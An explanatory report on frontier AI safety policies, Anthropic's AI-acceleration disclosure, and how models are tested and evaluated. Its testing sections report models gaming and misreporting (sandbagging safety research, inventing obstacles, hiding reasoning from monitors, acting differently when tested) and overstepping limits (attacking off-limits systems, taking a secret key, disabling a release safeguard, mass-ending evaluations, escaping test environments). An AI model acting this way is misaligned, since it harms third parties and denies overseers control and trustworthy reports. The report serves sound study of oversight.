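On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met one of its thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. The disclosure appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

A company can meet this threshold in two ways under Anthropic's policy. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

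- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.
- The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to accelerate further.

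Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company at double speed would therefore make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, rather than an 18-fold one.

Anthropic narrowed the definition in July 2026. The company does not count the threshold as met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays steady, even if progress would be far slower without the tools. Anthropic reasons that steady progress isn't a sign of the runaway acceleration it is worried about.

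*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

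Counting expectations makes sense because the research is already months old by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can examine a forecast much less easily than past data. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The evaluator METR, which had seen more of the evidence, had already said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

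The day before the filing, Anthropic had stated in a published document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But together they make it unclear which of Anthropic's duties now apply. Several depend on having a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. One of these duties is to get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model.

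For this stage, Anthropic plans to research unusual ways of protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers. It will keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will also test its models' behaviour more systematically, and try to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These measures are substantial, but they do not include a pause. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

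### When Anthropic would have to delay

Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

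Many situations fall under neither promise. Suppose Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because even one competitor without a strong safety argument is enough to rule it out. This looks like a fair description of a close race, and it would be hard for Anthropic to claim a clear lead while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength.

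Anthropic has also written that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That leaves it free to do the right thing, but an outsider could never show that it had failed to consider pausing.

### How the promise changed

The earlier policy was stricter. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic lists the main changes since then in its published version history and in the policy's changelog.

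| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promise to pause if adequate safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Promise kept; an overall argument that a model is far enough from the thresholds replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Separate threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress; end of the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders |
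| 3.0, February 2026 | General promise to pause dropped; promises to delay now depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may choose to pause in other cases |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI-accelerated progress |

The February 2026 rewrite made the biggest difference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. That version already set a separate threshold and required safeguards for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic had made its November announcement under that version, it would have had to show that those safeguards were ready or stop. The new policy let it continue and report its progress.

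Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

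In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on competition. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. An executive told *TIME*, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

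This argument has some force. The benefit of one company's pause depends on what the others do, and a pause that only changes who is in the lead might make nobody safer. But every leading company can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. The argument also leaves out the effect a pause might have on governments. A leading developer that stopped work and explained why would give them much stronger evidence of danger than another risk report would.

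People disagree about how firm the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay, a member of Anthropic's staff argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. The essay conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. In a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company in that way.

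In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred an open retreat to a quiet change just before a release. That preference seems right, because the Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain why in public, and Anthropic did so at length. However, a policy with no general promise to stop may not meet the last Seoul commitment. The signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy" in the extreme case, and a model's own risks are no smaller because a competitor is careless.

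### What would make OpenAI or Google stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clearer stopping rule. A model with "High" dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

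How strict the rule is depends on what OpenAI considers "adequate". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version for covering the risk that a model pursues harmful aims while the company uses it internally. But OpenAI generally didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, and the piece concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI came close to its own stopping point in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model, and had reached this conclusion only the night before. Failing to rule out a capability is different from finding it, so it was debatable whether the halt applied. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, so any halt was temporary.

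OpenAI's rule also has an exception based on competitors' behaviour. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI made any adjustment conditional on first confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment, and keeping its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI therefore has a duty that it can loosen in response to a rival, whereas Anthropic has no general duty to stop and takes one on only if its rivals are far behind or are all careful.

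Google's approach is more gradual. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, the fourth version in two years. It uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The first version, from May 2024, is reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Under that version, Google DeepMind planned to put development or release on hold, or to add further protocols instead, if a model got close to a critical level before safeguards were ready.

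In April 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added "Tracked Capability Levels", which start a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. These levels do not oblige Google to stop, though acting earlier should make an emergency stop less likely to be necessary. Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks, to guard against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

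Google DeepMind's chief executive seems to share Anthropic's doubts about stopping alone. Semafor reported that the heads of both companies had suggested no single AI company could slow development without help from regulators. If they are right, companies always needed government help to keep the promise to stop.

### The shared thresholds that governments planned

The day after the companies made their commitments in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to help by developing shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records two AI capabilities they agreed could pose severe risks. One was meaningfully helping "non-state actors" such as terrorists to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

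Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set the limits beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together to define when a risk becomes severe. The ministers wanted companies, academics and civil society to help write proposals, which were to be ready for discussion before the French summit in February 2025.

The plan seems to have lapsed as the summits turned to other subjects, and the Paris Call of November 2026 has no shared thresholds. It lists the companies' Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on, but not the agreement ministers made the next day (version from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

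Without a shared threshold, each developer decides for itself what risk is intolerable, and a company that sets a low limit gives an advantage to competitors that set higher ones. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this competitive problem as a reason for flexibility. A common limit would weaken the excuse that nobody else is stopping, though the tests would still be ambiguous.

In Paris, policymakers, researchers and developers instead committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. The framework would have shared technical standards and testing methods. It could eventually include thresholds, though the signatories set no deadline. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA*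 (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, which are not part of the Paris Call.

CeSIA, the French safety group, thought the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc, reporting the criticism, noted that it set no shared risk limits. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA wrote with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly in September, had already urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build more capable AI. The Paris signatories mentioned growing autonomy and loss of control as concerns, but set no such limit. Anthropic signed the Call on 9 November and told investors the next day that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

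A signatory could answer CeSIA that common tests have to come before common limits, because if two companies measure hacking ability differently, the same threshold will stop one and not the other. That is a fair point, but it is less convincing because governments had already set out to agree on thresholds two and a half years earlier.

### The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call

In the text on the Élysée's website, the Paris developers promise to be able to halt any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. The Seoul companies had not spelled out this commitment.

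Stopping a training run is fairly simple in principle. Engineers halt the job on the company's computers and make sure nobody restarts it from a saved copy. Stopping a model in internal use is harder, because many copies may be writing code and running experiments at once. Staff would need to know where every copy is running, cut off its access to accounts and other computers, and end any programs it had started. If a copy had reached a computer the company doesn't control, the promise would no longer cover it.

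The Paris signatories give "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a company might claim to have kept its promise with a mechanism that only restricts what a model can do. They also don't specify when a company should use the mechanism. In Seoul, a different set of companies agreed on the circumstances in which they would have to stop, but not on how they would do it. The five companies that made both promises could connect them by naming the thresholds at which they would use the mechanism.

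Someone also has to notice that a shutdown is necessary. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work. It plans to record and search all critical development work, partly in response to this danger.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the October version of the filing as Anthropic putting AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan and warning that it would lose to its rivals without it. An executive who shut down the models in internal use would also be stopping much of the company's research, probably on ambiguous evidence and without knowing whether competitors would stop too.

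## What testing before release involves

A company can act on a risk threshold only if it can tell when a model has reached it. Governments and companies have relied on testing for this since 2023 but have written little about how to do it.

### What the statements ask for

| Text | When to test | Dangers to test for | How to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | At several checkpoints, especially before release | Weapons, hacking, threats to health and safety, self-copying, bias, disinformation, chain reactions | In secure environments, with a mix of methods and written records |
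| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Across the life cycle | None listed in the clause on developers' responsibility | Through "safety testing" and "evaluations" |
| Bletchley session statement, 2023 | Before and after release | Threats to national security, public safety and society | With shared methods, to follow later |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Before release; before and during training "as appropriate" | Severe risks that each company identifies | Taking account of safeguards and foreseeable misuse |
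| September Call, 2026 | Before release | None listed | Under each company's own protocol, with outside evaluators |
| Paris Call (the "Paris Declaration" in the Dutch version), 2026 | No date set | Hacking, weapons, growing autonomy, loss of control | With common standards that nobody has written yet |

The Hiroshima code is the oldest of these texts and still the most practical. In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the G7 governments ask organisations to keep records of their data and decisions, and to publish details of their evaluations and red-teaming for every significant new release. They also want testing done in "secure environments". The later passages on testing don't repeat that phrase, but it became very important in 2026.

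Governments mentioned testing only briefly in their Bletchley declaration. According to the UK government's summary, participants in the next day's session went further and called for rigorous assessment before and after release. Testing after release makes sense because users find ways to use a model that testers never thought of.

The Seoul companies agreed that a risk assessment should consider both what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. A company that measures only a model's abilities has therefore done only part of what it promised. The companies also described red-teaming, by their own staff and by outsiders, as current best practice.

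The September Call uses the strongest word, "mandatory", but does not clearly call for a law. In the text from the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing". A company could meet this request by forbidding its own staff to release an untested model, a rule it could later change. The leaders' separate request to governments covers common standards, transparency and access to expertise, but not a legal duty to test, though some of the leaders may well want one.

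The Paris signatories were more interested in getting everyone to test in the same way. According to the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they want common standards and a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, stress test results and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that testers use to compare models). Published tasks can end up in the data that companies use to train the next model, so it would be safer to publish the methods and results and keep some of the tasks private.

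The dangers in these texts call for two kinds of test. Testers measure a model's capabilities to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon. To find out whether people might lose control of it, they also need to know what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The Paris signatories name misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developers and users did not intend. The closest the G7 governments came to this in 2023 was to list models that copy themselves or train other models.

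### One test campaign, step by step

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its test results the same day in a system card, a document developers issue with a new model to report its abilities and risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for hacking.

Testers begin by choosing a harm and describing it precisely enough to test. "Could help hackers" is too vague. OpenAI describes Astra's Critical ability in more detail. Given suitable tools and access, the model can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, and it doesn't need step-by-step human help. Each part of that description gives testers something to measure, such as whether the flaws are new and how much help the model needs.

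Developers then build or borrow tasks that stand in for the harm. OpenAI's included ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4 per cent of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 30.3 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a company blog post that collects OpenAI's figures.

To test what a model tends to do, testers have to give it a tempting chance to misbehave. OpenAI tested whether a model that kept failing at its assigned problem would cheat. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Getting this flag took effort, so a model was unlikely to reach it by accident.

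Small changes to a task can greatly change the result. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but the two would give readers very different ideas of the model.

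Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A low score may only mean that they gave the model poor instructions or too little time. They usually switch off the safeguards, supply good tools, and let the model reason at length and try more than once. On SRE-Bench, which measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. According to the blog post, OpenAI's highest hacking scores come from a version without the safeguards that customers get. That is the right version for a capability test, because a determined attacker may find a way around the safeguards.

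A score means little until testers compare it with something. OpenAI mostly compared Astra with Sol. Lower is better in every row of this table.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted, off-limits system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
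| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

These are large improvements, and Astra can't have practised on the first two tests, because OpenAI built them after it had finished training the model. But Sol, the model used for comparison, behaved badly in these tests, and Astra still looked for a way past a barrier about one time in five. According to OpenAI, most of those cases were low-stakes, and its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of them.

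Comparing a model with people gives a better idea of how dangerous it is in absolute terms. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model to be still well below the company's own researchers and engineers at AI research. Human comparisons take longer and cost more, however, and the results can still be ambiguous, as they were in Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology.

After measuring the model's abilities and habits, testers attack its safeguards. OpenAI used other AI models to generate requests meant to get past Astra's refusals, including an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training. Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, tried 1,810 attacks in which a document or web page contains hidden instructions, for example to steal data. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5 per cent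 for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or take another option, such as restricting access. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would at first limit advanced hacking work to a group of testers. Anthropic had released a single model in two forms in June. The public got Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and a few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards.

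OpenAI's decision was difficult because the test results conflicted. Astra broke rules less often than Sol, but its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, had become less useful for catching violations. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that good behaviour matters more than good monitoring, and it began monitoring all outside use of the model that involves tools. The decision relies heavily on the tests of behaviour, whose results are the most open to doubt if a model can tell that it is being tested.

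OpenAI released Astra at most about five weeks after its August warning about the model's hacking ability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version for only three days.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the trials are independent, a model that fails 1 per cent of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of doing this. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. They can't rule out a rate just below that, which would mean nearly 100,000 failures over 10 million similar requests.

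A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Many failures would also do no harm, because the person asking was only curious or the answer was wrong. For the worst dangers, however, one failure might be enough to cause serious harm, and experts cannot check three million answers about biological weapons by hand.

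The limit also holds only for requests like those in the test. Apollo gave Astra a research task that might lead it to falsify data, and explained in the instructions the harm false data would do. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit at 0.015 per cent. Leaving out the explanation was a fairly small change, but Astra then falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, which is eleven times the limit.

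Trials are often less independent than they look. On SRE-Bench, Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks at the first attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96 per cent of tasks within four attempts. It solved only 68.7 per cent because it kept failing at the same tasks. Similarly, 300 rewordings of one dangerous request may provide only as much information as a handful of independent trials. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, and once one finds wording that works, others can copy it.

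Tests can also overstate the danger. OpenAI chose hard cases for many of its tests and warned that the failure rates do not represent ordinary use. To test something closer to ordinary use, it took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and replayed the last step of each with Astra and with Sol. Another model simulated the tools and could run code in a copy of the original workspace, so Astra's actions could not affect a real system.

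An automated monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, someone asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, Astra changed a safeguard on software releases so that it could send out code nobody had reviewed.

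OpenAI calls such behaviour very rare, which is fair for a rate of 0.063 per cent. At that rate, 10 million similar tasks would still produce about 6,300 flags, which is easy to forget when a company publishes only a percentage.

### How good results can mislead

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Apollo found that Astra's chain of thought mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6 per cent. Given this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

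OpenAI's replayed tasks were more convincing because real people had written them for real work. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of cases. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had expressed that suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is probably the best evidence that Astra's improvement is not just better behaviour when it suspects a test.

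OpenAI removed only the suspicions that a model had put into words, but a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic looked for signs of suspicion inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. Anthropic found them in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the system card.

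OpenAI's count of flags may also have fallen partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. This matters more for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work, than for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI expects a monitor to catch without reading the reasoning.

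Suspicion that a test is simulated can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether the UK institute's exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacked outside targets only because it had recognized them as fake, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real life. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model. The attacks remain a concern, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing something out of bounds.

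A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A low score would then be weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, discloses that the model could sandbag without detection in tests where researchers pushed it to evade the monitors.

Two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra sometimes did something similar without instructions. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when researchers presented the work as making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when they presented it as safety research. Sol showed essentially no gap. Staff had also seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The behaviour had grown during training, and the monitors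 mostly missed it. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The drop in the quality of Astra's work was associated with its ethical doubts about the tasks. Many involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for these, but Astra did worse work without saying so. This finding concerns research tasks, so it doesn't show that Astra hid dangerous abilities in tests before its release. But the UK institute had looked for sabotage of safety research before the release and found none. It used a different test, in a simulated company, so one test can evidently miss a problem that another finds.

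Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of attempts to make it put a user's orders above those of its developer, so that test can no longer show whether the next model is better. OpenAI dropped two other tests of hidden instructions for the same reason. In hacking, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39.0 per cent on a newer version covering June to August 2026. A tester with only the old version would know that Astra was very capable but not where its abilities ended. Anthropic's quick biology tests have become less useful in the same way.

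Testers also make ordinary mistakes, and tight schedules probably make these more likely. Nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic corrected its June system card, which described a change in grading that the company had not yet made when it produced the scores. Neither error had much to do with catastrophic risk, but similar errors could occur in tests for it.

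### When a test before release comes too late

Testing just before release, however thorough, doesn't cover the period when a company's own staff are already using the model. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Section 1*, part of another reader's notes on the system card, and published the card at least five weeks later, in April. Anthropic then decided not to release the model generally because of its abilities, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive security work. That decision would have come too late if the model had been dangerous to use inside the company.

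Anthropic had partly foreseen the problem. Before it allowed the model into its internal coding tools, staff from several teams spent 24 hours running about a dozen quick checks. These included testing whether the model would try to smuggle out its own weights and replaying a week of real coding requests. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals. But according to *Section 4a* of the same reader's notes, the checks missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found in other ways.

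In one case, a user asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down every evaluation running on the system despite explicit warnings to be careful. Anthropic described such incidents as rare, and as reckless attempts to finish a difficult task. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes the company's admission that it had given the model more freedom and less supervision than earlier models because it seemed so reliable. Good test results had led staff to trust the model more, which made its rare failures more serious.

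A 24-hour check is still much better than none. OpenAI now also requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use it, then restricts its use for a period. It encrypts saved copies of the model, and its monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused noncompliant internal projects until they met the new rules. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before and during training only where appropriate, and Astra is a fairly clear case where it is.

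OpenAI tightened its rules partly because of what happened during testing. Capability tests can be risky because testers often switch off the safeguards, give the model powerful tools, and set it a problem that it may be unable to solve without cheating. This gives the model an incentive to escape the test environment if there is a way out.

Earlier OpenAI models attacked systems outside their task in a 2026 incident involving the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the incident. The company then built its planted-flag test to see whether Astra would do the same. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters report on the European Commission's plans to investigate the two companies.

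Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During evaluations and internal use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The delay seems more worrying than the tip, because a company that doesn't notice for weeks what its model did during a test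 can't be sure it understood the results.

Before the October report, the incidents had also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low". In its August risk report, Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests.

After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This brings it closer to the secure environments that the G7 asked for in 2023, and is easy to justify as an emergency measure. But a model that can't reach the real internet may notice that something is wrong, and testers then learn less about how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. The UK institute had the same problem when it simulated everything and Astra spotted some of the flaws in the simulation.

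OpenAI's replayed tasks may partly solve this problem, because they combine real requests with simulated tools. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the genuine record from a pair, the other model chose Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But a company can only replay the sort of work that people have already given to a model, so the method is less useful for testing a new ability that nobody has used yet.

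## Checks by outsiders: evaluators, governments and the public

Most of what the public knows about the tests on GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI, which built the model, designed most of the tests and chose which results to publish. OpenAI may have done this honestly and well, but readers mostly have to trust that it did. Independent evaluators and government institutes can check a company's account by testing the model themselves or reading the company's internal evidence. Everyone else depends on what companies, officials and employees disclose.

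### What companies have promised evaluators

In the September Call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders asked companies to accept independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". Under this wording, access is insufficient if the company withholds something an evaluator needs to tell whether a model is dangerous.

The Paris signatories chose weaker wording seven weeks later. In the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The promise doesn't mention access, and presumably each developer judges what is appropriate. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. They may have accepted the weaker wording to attract companies, since none had signed the September Call.

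The Seoul companies had promised even less on this point. They agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their AI systems, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

### What each level of access reveals

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about making a toxin and gets useful answers to 4. If the evaluator can only query the finished product, as a customer would, it can't tell whether the model lacks the information to answer the rest or has safeguards that block those answers.

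The company then supplies a version without safeguards, which gives useful answers to 120 of the questions. The evaluator now knows that the model has a dangerous ability and that the safeguards block 116 of the 120 useful answers. Those safeguards might be good enough if the company runs the model on its own computers. But the dangerous ability would be a strong reason not to publish the weights, because anyone who removed the safeguards would get all 120 answers. If the version without safeguards had also given useful answers to only 4 questions, publishing the weights would be much less worrying.

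| What the evaluator gets | What it can find out | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Whether some requests get past the safeguards | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| A version without safeguards | Much more about what the model can do | Whether the model is holding back |
| The model's reasoning and internal workings | Signs that the model suspects a test or is hiding something | How the company uses the model, and whether it has stronger ones |
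| Internal documents, data and interviews | Whether the company's claims match its own records | Whatever the company declines to share or never recorded |

Apollo Research could report how often Astra mentioned being tested only because it had access to the model's chain of thought. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview and looked inside the model for suspicion that it was being tested, which an evaluator with only the written answers could not have done. More access is of little use without time, and Apollo had its near-final version of Astra for three days.

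An evaluator needs more than access to a model to answer questions about the company itself. To learn whether staff follow the safety framework, or whether AI is speeding up the company's research, it has to see internal records and talk to the people who do the work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had that kind of access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, while it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

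Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access to this sort of data unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

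METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that are easy to specify. Most, but not all, of the team shared this view. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
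|---|---|---|
| Overall pace, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth in the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these fit the data about equally well |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Two competing explanations |
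| Share of the speed-up due to AI | About 80% | METR's own guess |

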